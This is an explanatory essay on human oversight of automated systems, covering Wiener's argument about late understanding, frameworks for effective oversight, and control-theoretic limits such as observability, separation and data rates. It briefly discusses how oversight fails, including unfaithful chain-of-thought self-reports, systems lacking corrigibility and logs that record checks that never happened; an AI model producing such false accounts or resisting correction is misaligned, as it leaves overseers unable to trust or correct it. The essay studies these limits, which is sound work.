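# Explanation, accountability and correction in the human oversight of automated systems

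## The supervisor, the account and the correction

In human oversight of an automated system, people supervise a machine or program and can influence what it does or what follows from it. Air traffic controllers, for example, oversee software that predicts collisions, and radiologists oversee programs that mark suspect regions on a scan. A supervisor can be a person, a body such as a regulator, or a second program that watches the first. Supervisors may be able to ask for an account of what the system did and why, to try to correct the system, or both. Much of the dispute over whether to require explanations from automated systems is about how much an account helps a supervisor make a correction.

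An account is anything that a system or its operator supplies to show what happened and why. A car's navigation app can illustrate the four kinds. A record, such as the saved track of a drive, shows where the car went and when, but not why. An explanation states what caused the output, such as "The app left the motorway because its traffic feed reported a jam." A justification states the reasons that should make the output right, such as "The longer road gets the driver home sooner." The explanation can be true while the justification fails, if the feed did report a jam but the jam had cleared an hour before. A self-report is an account that the system itself produces, such as the app's message that it has found a faster route. Because a self-report is defined by its origin, it may contain an explanation or a justification, and the supervisor then has to rely on the system under examination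 for the truth of either.

Corrections also come in four kinds. The driver can overrule a single output by ignoring one turn and going straight on. She can stop the app by switching it off. She can undo an effect, if it is reversible, by turning round and driving back to the motorway. Or she can alter the system by changing the settings so that the app avoids narrow roads, which changes every later journey. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) separates temporary intervention, after which the automation resumes, from lasting reconfiguration. In its example of a car that parks itself, the driver can halt the car until a group of preschoolers has passed, take over and park by hand, or make the car change direction further from a tree for this one manoeuvre. Herrmann argues that people who have to step in repeatedly would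 do better to reconfigure or replace the system.

Many of these systems are now language models, which developers train on large amounts of text and which respond to requests by generating more text. An agent is a system that pursues a task over several steps, taking actions such as running programs or sending messages. Many agents are built on a language model. Before it answers or acts, a language model may generate a passage of reasoning, called its chain of thought, which looks like a self-report but may or may not be accurate.

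In all these cases, the system acts, and the supervisor receives an account, judges whether something is wrong and sends back a correction. The system then acts again and the supervisor looks again, forming a feedback loop. In *An historical essay on cybernetics*, Asaro gives the thermostat as a simple example. It turns the heat on when the room gets too cold and off when the room warms up, so the effect of each action determines the next.

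In control theory, the mathematics of steering systems, observability is whether an observer can work out what matters inside a system from its outputs, and controllability is whether the available inputs can bring the system to a desired state. Supervision can also fail in other ways. An explanation may lack faithfulness, which is the degree to which it reports what in fact produced the output. The supervisor may accept a wrong output that they could have overruled, which researchers call overreliance. The system may lack corrigibility, a disposition to allow and assist correction by its legitimate supervisors. The account may also reach nobody who can act on the conduct it describes. Accountability, in the sense used here, is a relation in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court or a regulator, that can question, judge and impose consequences. It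 presupposes answerability, which means being someone or something of whom people can properly demand reasons.

### Wiener's argument of 1960

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, wrote *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). In it he argued against the common assurance that people can interfere with a machine whenever they like because nothing comes out of it that they have not put in. His counterexample was a checkers program that reviewed past games and adjusted the weight it gave to each feature of a position, looking for the weights that best matched wins. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such programs could beat their programmers. The programmer had chosen the features but no longer effectively understood many of the steps by which the machine chose its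 moves.

Wiener granted that people may in principle be able to understand anything they build, sooner or later, but he denied that they will necessarily understand such a machine while it is still running, or even within a generation. A criticism of the machine may therefore be correct but come too late to matter, just as a driver may hit a wall before he can react to seeing it.

Wiener described human action as feedback action, meaning that people adjust what they do according to what they learn about its effects. Even when some action would change a machine's course, the people in charge may lack the information they need to choose it. If the machine works through its data faster than they can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off."

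Wiener made the point with a comparison from neurology. He held that locomotor ataxia can be as much of a deprivation as paralysis, which takes away movement. A patient with ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves, but he no longer gets signals from his muscles and tendons about what position he is in or whether he is about to fall, so he cannot stand up. A supervisor who has a working stop button but no idea when to press it is in the same position.

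A machine's speed is only part of the problem. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. This takes months rather than milliseconds, but production still outpaces the information the owner needs. Wiener thought that people and machines work on different time scales, and that this causes trouble whichever is faster. The "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when American stock averages fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes, is a more familiar example. Technology and Society's *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (2017) connects it with Wiener's driver because observers later blamed computerised trading programs.

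Wiener went on to make two recommendations. The first was that if a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to interfere in time, its users should be sure beforehand that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. He illustrated this warning with folk tales about magic that grants wishes literally. Four years later, in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a U.S. News & World Report interview about computers and nuclear war, he asked for systems that would show people what would happen if they pushed the button under many different circumstances, and when not to push it. Such systems would give people an account before the act, but they would solve the problem of late understanding only to the extent that their forecasts were good.

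Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* in September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces a passage in which he insisted that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's or derive from them by rules the programmer specified. He may well be right about where a machine's purposes come from, but the argument about information still holds, because a program without a will can finish its work before anyone has understood it. Samuel (1981) later called Wiener's fears about automation "largely unjustified" in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, but he was judging how computers had turned out by then, which does not show that a supervisor will have the information he needs.

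### Account and correction as separate powers

Wiener's comparison yields four cases, once we ask separately whether an adequate account arrives in time and whether the supervisor can change anything.

| | Supervisor can correct | Supervisor cannot correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Adequate account** | A radiologist sees which region of a scan a program flagged, and can change the report | A bank clerk reads full reasons for every loan refusal, and has no authority to reverse one |
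| **No adequate account** | A factory owner can halt the line, but has no sales figures | The clerk sees only the word "refused", and cannot reverse it |

The clerk, who has reasons but no authority, is like a person with paralysis, and the factory owner is like a person with ataxia. Both are slightly better off than someone with neither reasons nor authority. The clerk can pass the reasons to someone with more power or keep them for use in court. The owner can still shut the line on a hunch, though this stops good production along with bad.

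Herrmann regards review and intervention as inseparable, with review a precondition of continuous human control. That seems right for continuous control, but his own parking example shows that the information needed to intervene does not have to come from the system. The driver who stops the car for the preschoolers has looked out and seen them, so she needs no account from the car. But if the car is about to roll onto the unprotected ground around a tree and she wants to do more than stop it, Herrmann argues that she should know whether a camera is dirty, whether the sensors were never meant for such a case, or whether the software is misreading good data.

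### The conditions of effective oversight

Power and information are not enough if the supervisor is asleep or malicious. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a supervisor is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

Causal power means that the supervisor can make a real difference to the system or its effects. How much power the supervisor needs depends on the setting. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, whereas someone supervising a program that assesses university applicants may only need to be able to disregard its recommendations. The condition rules out "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a decision that the workplace ignores by default.

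Epistemic access is sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of the decision at hand. The supervisor has to understand roughly what the system is doing, what the risks are, which interventions exist and what each would bring about. Much of this knowledge concerns the interventions, and even a good explanation of why a program refused a loan does not cover what happens if the clerk reverses the refusal.

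Self-control is the ability to choose any of the available courses of action and follow through. Exhaustion or boredom can destroy it. If watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander, the oversight fails however good the controls are. Finally, having fitting intentions means wanting to do the job. A racist supervising an admissions program could have power, knowledge and self-control and still make the outcome worse by overruling the program whenever it ranked people of colour highly.

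Sterz and colleagues also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility, so that an effective supervisor is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. They caution against reading this as a legal definition. If they are right, a company cannot make someone morally responsible for a system's errors merely by naming him its supervisor. He must also have the means to know about the errors and prevent them.

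Sterz and colleagues also note that the supervisor can be asked to account for her decisions. If she feels obliged to explain her conduct, she may pay closer attention. But if she must file a report each time she overrules the system, and doubts that she can explain her decision well, she may let a bad output stand. Sterz and colleagues offer this as a possibility and did not test it. Their conditions are also deliberately loose, since how much knowledge is "sufficient" and how much effectiveness is enough depend on the context.

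### From one supervisor to an organisation

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds on these conditions with a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. Its main change is to treat oversight as a process that an organisation runs, rather than as the state of one person's mind and powers. People monitor the system, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and the effects of the intervention inform the next round of monitoring.

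In the framework, epistemic access requires that the relevant information is available and that the supervisor notices it and interprets it correctly. A log file can contain the relevant line and still make it hard to notice. For intervention, Gaube and colleagues ask whether the personnel are able to act, which includes their authority, skill, willingness and coordination with others. They also ask whether a suitable action is feasible, given its cost, the effort and the time left. The framework has no separate heading for self-control, but it includes lapses of attention among the reasons people miss information.

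They also divide the work between at least three layers of oversight. In their hiring example, a program transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 percent. Poor audio makes the transcripts worse, especially for people whose first language is not English, and this can lower their scores. A hiring manager, in the real-time layer, sees the word error rate for one applicant and can ignore the score. A technician, in the systemic layer, watches scores across groups and can stop the scoring program. Compliance officers judge whether a reported pattern is unfair, and can also stop the program or propose repairs. Each needs a different account, since no single interview would reveal the pattern the technician is looking for. The corrections listed for the case include overruling, stopping and suggesting changes to the system, but none reopens the application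 of someone the firm has already rejected.

Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective insofar as it makes harm less likely and less severe. This test is stricter than a list of conditions, because a well-informed supervisor with full powers may still fail to reduce harm. They have not yet run this test, but they applied a documentation template to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found it useful for exposing gaps. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two designated supervisors would each leave responsibility to the other. They warn that explainability and transparency do not guarantee understanding or reliable intervention, and that supervisors without real agency can create an illusion of control. For systems of many interacting agents, real-time oversight may be infeasible, and guardrails may have to be in place before deployment, which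 is close to Wiener's eventual conclusion.

A useful account has to be true, show the supervisor what the correction requires, and arrive in time. The supervisor then has to use it well, the system has to accept the change, and someone has to answer for the result. Does requiring an account make accountability and effective intervention more likely, or can an institution meet the requirement without achieving either?

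## What a supervisor must observe in order to steer: control theory

Wiener's comparison with ataxia implies that control needs information as much as power, but it does not specify how much information is enough. In *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked what kind of information, and how much, a given type of control requires. The theory that followed gives exact answers for simple systems.

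Kalman called the object under control the plant. If the plant is a car, the inputs are what the driver can change, such as the accelerator and the steering wheel, and the outputs are what she can measure directly, such as her speed. The state is the smallest set of numbers needed to predict what the plant will do, given the later inputs. A car's state includes its present position and speed but not the route it took to get there, because the route doesn't affect where the car goes next.

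In human oversight, an account acts as an output, and a correction such as overruling or stopping the system acts as an input. Altering the system is different because it replaces the plant with another one. The supervisor can rarely observe the whole state, so she has to infer it from the outputs.

### Observability and controllability

The theory is most complete for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes and add up. If x(k) is the list of n state numbers at step k, u(k) the input and y(k) the output, then

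x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)

y(k) = Cx(k)

The matrix A describes how the state changes without input, B describes which parts of the state the input acts on, and C describes which parts the sensor measures.

A system is completely controllable if, from every starting state, some sequence of inputs brings the state to zero in finite time. Zero represents the state the supervisor wants. A system is completely observable if a finite run of outputs is enough to determine the entire state exactly.

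The tests for controllability and observability need only the system's matrices. An input first moves the state in the directions that B contains. The system's own motion turns that movement into AB one step later, then into A²B, and so on. The system is completely controllable if and only if the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n, meaning that its columns include n independent directions. The observability test stacks C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ on top of one another, so that each further row describes what the sensor shows of the starting state one step later. This matrix must also have rank n. Neither test needs more than n steps, because once a step adds no new direction, no later step does.

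For example, a two-wheeled delivery robot might start with a lean of 1 degree from the vertical and 8 degrees of excess heat in its motor. At every step, the lean doubles unless something corrects it, and the excess heat halves. The supervisor can drive the wheels, which changes only the lean, but her only sensor is a thermometer in the motor. Without correction, she reads 8, 4, 2, 1 while the lean goes 1, 2, 4, 8. Guessing the lean does not help her for long. If she applies the push that would cancel a lean of 1 degree, but the true lean is 1.1 degrees, 0.2 degrees remain after the push, and six steps later the robot is leaning by nearly 13 degrees.

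With the connections swapped, the sensor shows the lean, but the supervisor controls only a cooling fan. She has accurate figures at every step but cannot stop the robot from falling.

The swap is an instance of Kalman's Principle of Duality. A system's dual exchanges the place where the input acts with the place where the sensor reads, transposes A and reverses the direction of time. A system is completely controllable if and only if its dual is completely observable, so every theorem about controllability yields one about observability. The principle relates two different systems, however, and being able to observe a system does not guarantee being able to steer it. The dual of the robot with a thermometer and driven wheels is a robot with a tilt sensor and a fan. Both fall over, because the first cannot measure its tilt and the second cannot correct it.

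### Which parts matter

One input and one sensor can be connected to the robot's two quantities in four ways. Each rank test gives 1 instead of the required 2 for all four arrangements, but one arrangement still works.

| Input changes | Sensor shows | Rank in each test | Can feedback keep the robot upright? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | Heat | 1 of 2 | No |
| Heat | Lean | 1 of 2 | No |
| Heat | Heat | 1 of 2 | No |
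| Lean | Lean | 1 of 2 | Yes |

When the supervisor can both measure the robot's lean and act on it, she reads the lean and applies a push that cancels twice that amount, so the robot is upright at the next step. She can neither observe nor control the heat, but it dies away by itself.

A system's modes are the independent patterns in which its state grows or decays. In the lecture slides *Controllable and Observable Subspaces Kalman Canonical Decomposition*, Chen calls a system stabilisable if its inputs can influence every unstable mode, and detectable if its outputs reveal every unstable mode. A mode that neither grows nor decays counts as unstable here, because it never goes to zero unaided. In general, feedback from the outputs can stabilise a linear system exactly when the system is both stabilisable and detectable.

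A supervisor obviously cannot stabilize a growing mode that she has no way to influence, but the same is true of one she cannot observe. For example, if two robots have the same motor temperature, but one is upright and the other leans by 1 degree, any rule based only on temperature gives both the same pushes. Whatever those pushes are, the difference between their leans grows from 1 degree to 2 to 4, so at least one robot falls.

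An account can leave out a great deal and still be enough for correction, provided that whatever it leaves out stays harmless when left alone. The supervisor has to know beforehand that the system meets this condition, since she cannot learn it from the account.

Kalman (1963) proved in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* that every linear system divides into four parts, according to whether the inputs affect a part and whether the outputs reveal it. These parts match the four cases of the radiologist, the clerk and the factory owner, though one system can contain several of them at once. Kalman's example is a small electrical network with a matched inductor and capacitor, whose input is a voltage and whose output is a current. The voltage changes the sum of the magnetic flux and the electric charge, but this sum has no effect on the current. The current does depend on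 the difference between the flux and the charge, which the voltage cannot change.

Kalman then worked out what an outsider can learn about a system by experiment. If the outsider starts with the system at rest, sends a short pulse into each input in turn and records the outputs, the results depend only on the part of the system that the inputs affect and the outputs reveal. One of Kalman's examples has three modes, one of which grows more than sevenfold in each unit of time. The term for the growing mode cancels in the usual formula relating input to output, so the formula describes only the two modes that die away. Gilbert (1963) likewise warned that an unobservable system has modes of behaviour that nobody can determine from the available outputs. Kalman noted that on an analogue computer, an unstable hidden part can amplify small amounts of noise unnoticed until the machine exceeds its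 operating range and stops working.

An inspector who tests an automated system only by feeding it cases and recording its responses may have a complete and accurate record of the tests and still have no information about the part of the system that will cause trouble. Kalman's theorem shows a similar limit, but only for linear systems.

### Estimating first, then steering

Sensors often show a mixture. Suppose the robot has a tilt sensor that the motor warms, so that it reads one degree too high for every degree of excess heat. Its first reading is 9, made up of 1 degree of lean and 8 of heat. If nobody pushes the robot, the next reading is 6, made up of 2 and 4. The supervisor knows that the lean doubles and the heat halves, so she can solve two equations:

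lean + heat = 9

2 × lean + ½ × heat = 6

The readings give a starting lean of 1 and a starting heat of 8. A sensor that shows one number at a time is enough to find both unknowns because they change at different rates. If both doubled at each step, the readings would be 9, 18, 36, and no number of readings would separate lean from heat.

The timing of the supervisor's observations also matters. As Kalman pointed out, a system can become unobservable if someone samples it at an interval that matches its rhythm. If a photographer takes one picture per full swing of a frictionless pendulum, the pendulum is in the same place in every picture, and the pictures don't show its speed.

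For a larger system, the supervisor can run a copy of the plant's equations on a computer, give the copy every input that she gives the plant, and adjust it whenever its predicted output differs from the real one. The state of the copy is her estimate of the state of the plant. Kalman found the adjustment that makes the estimate exact after the fewest possible readings. If L is a matrix that sets the size of the adjustments, the error e in the estimate follows

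e(k+1) = (A − LC)e(k)

The input u does not appear in this equation, because it moves the plant and the copy equally. A designer can therefore choose how to estimate without knowing how the supervisor will steer, and choose how to steer as though the estimate were the truth. This is the separation principle, and it completes the argument about stabilising a system. If the outputs reveal every unstable mode, the designer can make the estimation error in those modes shrink to zero. If the inputs also influence every unstable mode, steering by the estimate can stabilise them. Kalman (1968) shows in *Lectures on Controllability and Observability* that, when the supervisor knows the state, feedback can produce any chosen set of growth rates if and only if the system is completely controllable.

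A version of this result also holds for systems with random noise. If the system is linear, the noise is normally distributed and the penalty for an error grows with its square, the best policy is to make the best estimate of the system's state and then act as if that estimate were certain. If all supervision were like this, an institution could have one team design its accounts and another design its corrections, without the two needing to consult each other.

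The separation principle fails for nonlinear systems in general. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen published a counterexample showing that it can fail even for a linear system with bell-curve noise and squared penalties. Two controllers, call them Ada and Ben, act one after the other on a single number, trying to bring it close to zero. Ada acts first and sees the number exactly, but is penalized for every change she makes. Ben can change it without penalty, but sees it only through noise.

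In a much-studied case, the number starts at random around zero with a standard deviation of 5, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and Ada's penalty is 0.04 times the square of her change. If Ada does nothing, Ben's best guess leaves an average squared error of about 0.96. If she cancels the number herself, her average penalty is 1. No rule that makes each change proportional to what the controller sees brings the total noticeably below 0.96. But if Ada moves every positive number to +5 and every negative number to −5, her average penalty is about 0.40, and Ben almost never guesses wrong because he only has to tell +5 from −5. Ada makes these changes so that Ben can read the number, and they do little to bring it nearer to zero. Nobody has yet found the best possible rule, even for a problem this small.

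The operator of an automated system is often in Ada's position. A firm might pay to have its program sort borderline cases into a few clearly distinct categories just so that a reviewer can tell them apart. Whether that is worth the money depends on what the reviewer can change, so the firm has to design the program's explanations together with the reviewer's means of correction.

Cui, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Prediction-Based Properties of Discrete-Event Systems*, describe another case in which separation fails. If a requirement concerns the system's current state, a designer can judge each control decision by what has already happened. But if people must be able to predict a failure before it occurs, their predictions depend on control decisions that the designer has not yet settled, and those decisions depend in turn on the predictions. Cui and colleagues therefore make provisional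 assumptions about future states, then choose control decisions that are consistent with them.

### Histories that look alike

Many supervised systems behave as a sequence of events, with no quantity, such as an angle of lean, that a person can adjust up or down. A bank's software, for example, receives a request, checks an identity, and pays. In the 1980s Peter Ramadge and W. Murray Wonham introduced a theory for such systems. The supervisor sees some of the events and can block some of them, but in the basic theory she cannot make any event happen. The specification is the set of event sequences that she should allow.

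Controllability and observability have different meanings here, which *Active Prognosis and Diagnosis of Modular Discrete-Event Systems* (Hu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) defines formally. A specification is controllable if the supervisor can block every event that would turn an allowed history into a forbidden one. It is observable if she never needs to respond differently to two allowed histories that look the same to her. If she must block an event after one of them, that event must not be allowed after the other.

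The central theorem is that a supervisor can exactly enforce a given specification if and only if the specification is controllable and observable. *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (Cai, Zhang and Wonham, 2013) gives the same two conditions for a supervisor who must also keep the system able to finish its task.

Suppose the bank's software has three events: a request, an identity check and a payment. After a request, it may run the check and then pay, or pay straight away. For simplicity, every check succeeds. The supervisor can see requests and payments but not checks, and can block only payments. The specification requires that the software never pay without a check and always be allowed to pay after one.

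Once a request has come in, the supervisor cannot tell whether the check has taken place, because the histories "request" and "request, check" look the same to her. But she should block payment after the first and allow it after the second. The specification is controllable but not observable, so no supervisor can enforce it. She could prevent unchecked payments by blocking all payments, but then honest customers would not get their money either.

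If the system adds a log entry whenever a check takes place, the two histories look different to the supervisor, which can then block payment until the entry appears. The specification is now both controllable and observable, so the supervisor can enforce "never pay unchecked" without stopping payments that have been checked.

Suppose instead that the log exists but payments go out through a channel that the supervisor cannot block. The software can pay immediately after a request, and no log, however long, lets her prevent it. The specification is then observable but not controllable. In *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation*, Tong and Cai (2026) point out that neither property implies the other in the traditional theory, and the two versions of the bank show why.

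Tong and Cai also study supervisors who can force certain events to happen before anything else the system might do next. By the definitions in their paper, a supervisor who can force the identity check after each request can enforce the bank's specification with no log entry and no power to block payments. If the check has not yet happened, her command makes it happen before the payment. If it has already happened, there is nothing left to force and the payment goes ahead. She issues the same command in both cases, so she does not need extra information to tell them apart.

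An account meant for correction therefore only has to separate histories that call for different decisions. The entry recording the check is useful because it separates histories with a check from those without one. No amount of detail about the customer, the time of day or the software's internal calculations would help if those histories still looked the same. Which histories the account has to separate also depends on the supervisor's powers. The definition of observability used by Hu and colleagues applies only to events that she can block. If she gained the power to refuse requests from one branch, and had a reason to use it, she would need to know which branch each request came from.

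This argument has limits even within the theory. Someone has to list the supervisor's decisions in advance, and a supervisor cannot tell from a log that contains only the word "checked" that the checks have become worthless. A court later trying to find out who skipped a check has different decisions to make, so it may need details that the supervisor does not.

The timing of the account matters too. Hu and colleagues study diagnosability, which holds if, within a bounded number of events after any hidden fault, the visible events show for certain that the fault occurred. Suppose the bank's supervisor sees no checks as they happen, but receives a nightly report of every payment that went out without one. She then learns of every skipped check that led to a payment, which may be enough to recover the money or discipline someone, but she learns too late to stop the payment.

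When a specification is not observable, there may be no single best compromise. Suppose staff can switch the identity check off for maintenance, and no payment may go out while it is off. The supervisor can lock the switch in the "on" position, but if she leaves it unlocked she cannot see whether anyone has used it. She can enforce the rule either by locking the switch and allowing payments, or by leaving it unlocked and blocking all payments. She cannot allow both payments and use of the switch, because she would not know when to block payments. The general reason, as Cai and colleagues explain, is that two observable specifications can combine into one that is not observable.

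Cai and colleagues propose a stricter property, relative observability, which always yields a unique most permissive answer. In their two examples, a guideway and a set of automated vehicles, it permits more than normality, an older and even stricter property. But when we apply it to the maintenance switch, with the original specification as the reference, the unique answer is to leave the switch free and block all payments. A bank would probably prefer the other policy. We can use the mathematics to find which compromises are enforceable, but someone still has to choose between them.

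### Variety and the good regulator

The British psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby approached the same problem by counting states. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he called the number of distinguishable states something can take its variety. Under his law of requisite variety, only variety in the responses can reduce the variety that disturbances produce in the outcomes.

Take a supervisor who faces six kinds of fault and has two responses. Assume that under any one response, different faults lead to different outcomes. A given outcome can then arise from at most two of the faults, one for each response, so the six faults lead to at least three different outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, she needs at least six responses. She also has to be able to tell the faults apart, because if her only information is an alarm that is either on or off, and her response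 depends only on the alarm, she will never use more than two of the six. (How fast the information has to arrive is a further matter.)

This argument depends on the assumption that different faults lead to different outcomes under the same response. A stop button breaks that assumption, because pressing it leaves a factory robot standing still whatever has gone wrong. If standing still is safe, one response is enough for any number of faults, and the supervisor only needs to know that something is wrong. An aircraft in flight has no such button, so its supervisor needs more responses and more information. The law therefore does not imply that a supervisor must be as complicated as the system she supervises.

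In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", where a regulator is anything that acts to keep a system's outcomes under control. The proof establishes much less than the title states. Taken literally, the title would seem to imply that nobody can supervise a system well without understanding how it works.

Conant and Ashby measured a regulator's success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is lowest when the outcome is always the same. They showed that among the regulators that achieve the lowest possible entropy, the simplest always give the same response to the same state of the system. They called this rule from states to responses a model. Such a model can leave out almost everything about the system. "Pay if checked, otherwise block" is a model of the bank's software in this sense, and so is "always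 press stop", which gives every state the same response. Neither rule could be used to predict or explain what the software does.

The theorem's measure of success is also odd because it rewards predictable outcomes even when they are bad. A regulator that always lets a robot fall to the left can score as well as one that keeps it upright. In its original form, the theorem lets the regulator's response depend directly on the system's state, but most supervisors have difficulty because they see only part of that state.

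The separation principle gives a better reason for a supervisor to have a model. When the motor warms the tilt sensor, each reading mixes the lean with the effect of the heat, so the supervisor can recover the lean only because she knows how both change over time. Her equations can predict these changes, unlike a rule that only maps states to responses. The model still only needs to cover the quantities she needs to steer and anything mixed with them in her readings.

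### Where the analogy stops

All these theorems take the specification as given. A designer decides that the robot should stay upright or that the bank should never pay unchecked, and the mathematics determines whether a supervisor can achieve this. A sensor reading, such as a lean of 1 degree, may be accurate or inaccurate, but it is not a justification that anyone could dispute. If the bank's software refuses a customer and gives her low income as the reason, she can reply that income should not matter for this kind of payment. She is objecting to the specification, and the theory has no event or variable that represents her objection. An account may therefore be adequate for steering and still give a forum no justification to question.

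The theory of discrete events also assumes that an account may omit events but never includes one that did not happen. It models observation by deleting from the true history the events that the supervisor cannot see. In the bank, the log entry solves the problem only if it appears when a check has taken place and at no other time. If the software can write "checked" without checking, the supervisor again cannot tell the two histories apart. Engineers can extend the theory to noisy or faulty sensors, but they then need to know something about how the errors arise.

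These examples also assume that the supervisor knows the plant. She recovered the robot's lean from the mixed readings because she knew that the lean doubles at each step. If it actually triples, the first two readings are 9 and 7, and her equations give a starting lean of about 1.7 degrees instead of 1. They also predict a third reading of 8.5. The sensor shows 11, so she can tell that her model is wrong, but not yet how, and the robot is already leaning by 9 degrees.

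## How much information a correction needs, and how soon

So far we have assumed that the delivery robot's supervisor gets exact readings at every step and that every push works. In practice, reports are often coarse or late, and commands sometimes fail. For linear systems, engineers have calculated how much coarseness and unreliability a supervisor can cope with, and how much worse she does when reports are late.

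### Bits per step

Suppose the supervisor knows only that the robot is leaning at most 1 degree to the left or right. The lean doubles at each step, so without a push it could be 2 degrees either way at the next one. If the robot can send her one of two messages, "left" or "right", she learns which half of the range the lean is in and can aim her push at the middle of that half. The next lean is then within 1 degree of the vertical again. The messages give her just enough information to keep the range from growing. If the wind can add up to 0.1 degrees at each step, her uncertainty grows by that much every time and the robot eventually falls.

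With a third message, "middle", she can divide the range into thirds. The lean is then within 0.77 degrees after one step, within 0.61 after two, and eventually within about 0.3.

A choice between two messages carries at most 1 bit of information, and a choice between eight carries at most 3. The data-rate theorem gives the number of bits per step, R, that the supervisor must receive to keep a linear system bounded:

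R > Σ log₂|λᵢ|

Each λᵢ is an eigenvalue of the matrix A, the factor by which one of the system's modes grows at each step. The sum covers only the unstable modes, so the heat in the robot's motor, which dies away by itself, adds nothing. An error that doubles needs more than 1 bit per step, and one that grows eightfold needs more than 3. A system with both needs more than 4. *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (Kostina and Hassibi, 2016) credits Tatikonda and Mitter with extending the theorem from one growing error to several.

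*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) shows that, to control a single growing error, the number of different messages the supervisor needs is the growth factor, rounded down, plus one. An error that doubles needs three messages, and one that grows eightfold needs nine. The paper's scheme also copes with disturbances that are usually small but occasionally huge. If the error grows by a factor of less than two, one yes-or-no message per step is enough. Most messages indicate which side of zero the error is on, but at set times the message shows whether the error is still within the expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops correcting, searches wider and wider ranges until it finds the error, and then resumes. So even when messages are as short as possible, the supervisor has to use some of them to check that her picture of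 the system is still right.

Providing more information than the minimum makes errors smaller, up to a point. In one example from Kostina and Hassibi, errors become very large at rates below about 1.4 bits per step. Raising the rate from there to about 4.3 bits reduces them greatly, but raising it further brings almost no improvement.

These amounts are tiny compared with a page of text, which contains thousands of bits, so few supervisors will fail because their reports are too short. But only information about the growing error helps, and it has to reach the supervisor before she decides. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (Dubnov, 2026) distinguishes between how much information a message could carry, how much it contributes to the receiver's action, and how fast uncertainty grows. In the paper's simulation of a four-limbed walking machine, each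 limb used either its own force sensor or those of the other limbs. When one limb was lost, using the other limbs' sensors reduced the machine's distance from its path from 2.19 to 1.50. When only the weak central signal dropped out, using them made almost no difference.

Dubnov also warns against applying the theorem to nonlinear systems, where a machine can remain predictable while following the wrong path. Nobody can use the theorem to calculate the minimum number of bits needed to supervise a bank's software.

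### The power to act

Even with a perfect account of an error, a supervisor can't correct it if her command doesn't take effect. *Control Capacity* (Ranade and Sahai, 2017) measures this second limit in bits as well. In its model, the supervisor sees the error but does not know how strongly her next command will act on it. Control capacity is the rate at which she can remove uncertainty from the system. She can contain an error that grows by a factor of a at each step if the capacity is greater than log₂ a, but not if it is less. The minimum rate is therefore log₂ a both for the account and for the power to correct.

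Suppose each push takes effect with probability p and otherwise does nothing. The best push cancels the whole lean. If it works, the lean is zero. If it fails, the lean doubles and its square quadruples, so the average squared lean changes by a factor of 4(1 − p) at each step. At p = 0.8, it shrinks by a fifth each time. At p = 0.7, it grows by a fifth each time and is six times as large after ten steps. In general, the capacity of such a command is

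C = −½ log₂(1 − p)

This is more than 1 bit only if p is above 0.75. Below that, no account can help, because the calculation already assumes the supervisor knows the lean exactly.

The figure of 0.75 depends on squaring the error. Ranade and Sahai's formulas give other limits for other definitions of keeping a system under control.

| What has to stay bounded | Reliability needed for a doubling error | Reliability needed for an eightfold error |
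|---|---|---|
| Average size of the error | More than 0.5 | More than 0.875 |
| Average squared error | More than 0.75 | More than 0.984 |
| The error itself, with certainty | 1 | 1 |

At p = 0.7 the robot is close to upright most of the time, but rare runs of failed pushes make it lean very far. Whether that is acceptable depends on how fast the harm increases with the size of the error. If one large error is much worse than many small ones, the supervisor needs a more reliable command.

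Ranade and Sahai also calculated the value of knowing in advance how a command will act. For a push that either works or does nothing, their formula for the average squared error gives no gain, because a supervisor who knows that the next push will fail still cannot correct the lean. But if a command might push in either direction, knowing which way can be very valuable. In one of their examples, a single bit of this information raises the capacity, by one measure, by slightly more than one bit. This fits the argument of Sterz and colleagues that a supervisor has to know what her interventions would do.

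### The cost of being late

Kostina and colleagues prove that a constant delay does not change the minimum number of messages. But the delay does make the errors larger. If the supervisor's information is five steps old, an error that doubles at each step has grown by a factor of 2⁵, or 32, before she can respond to it.

In the windy example, three messages without delay hold the lean to about 0.3 degrees. If she instead gets an exact reading five steps late, the lean can reach 6.3 degrees. Both results are stable in the theorem's sense because the lean stays bounded. But if the robot tips over at 5 degrees, it can fall when she relies on the late reading, even though the cruder, prompt messages would keep it upright.

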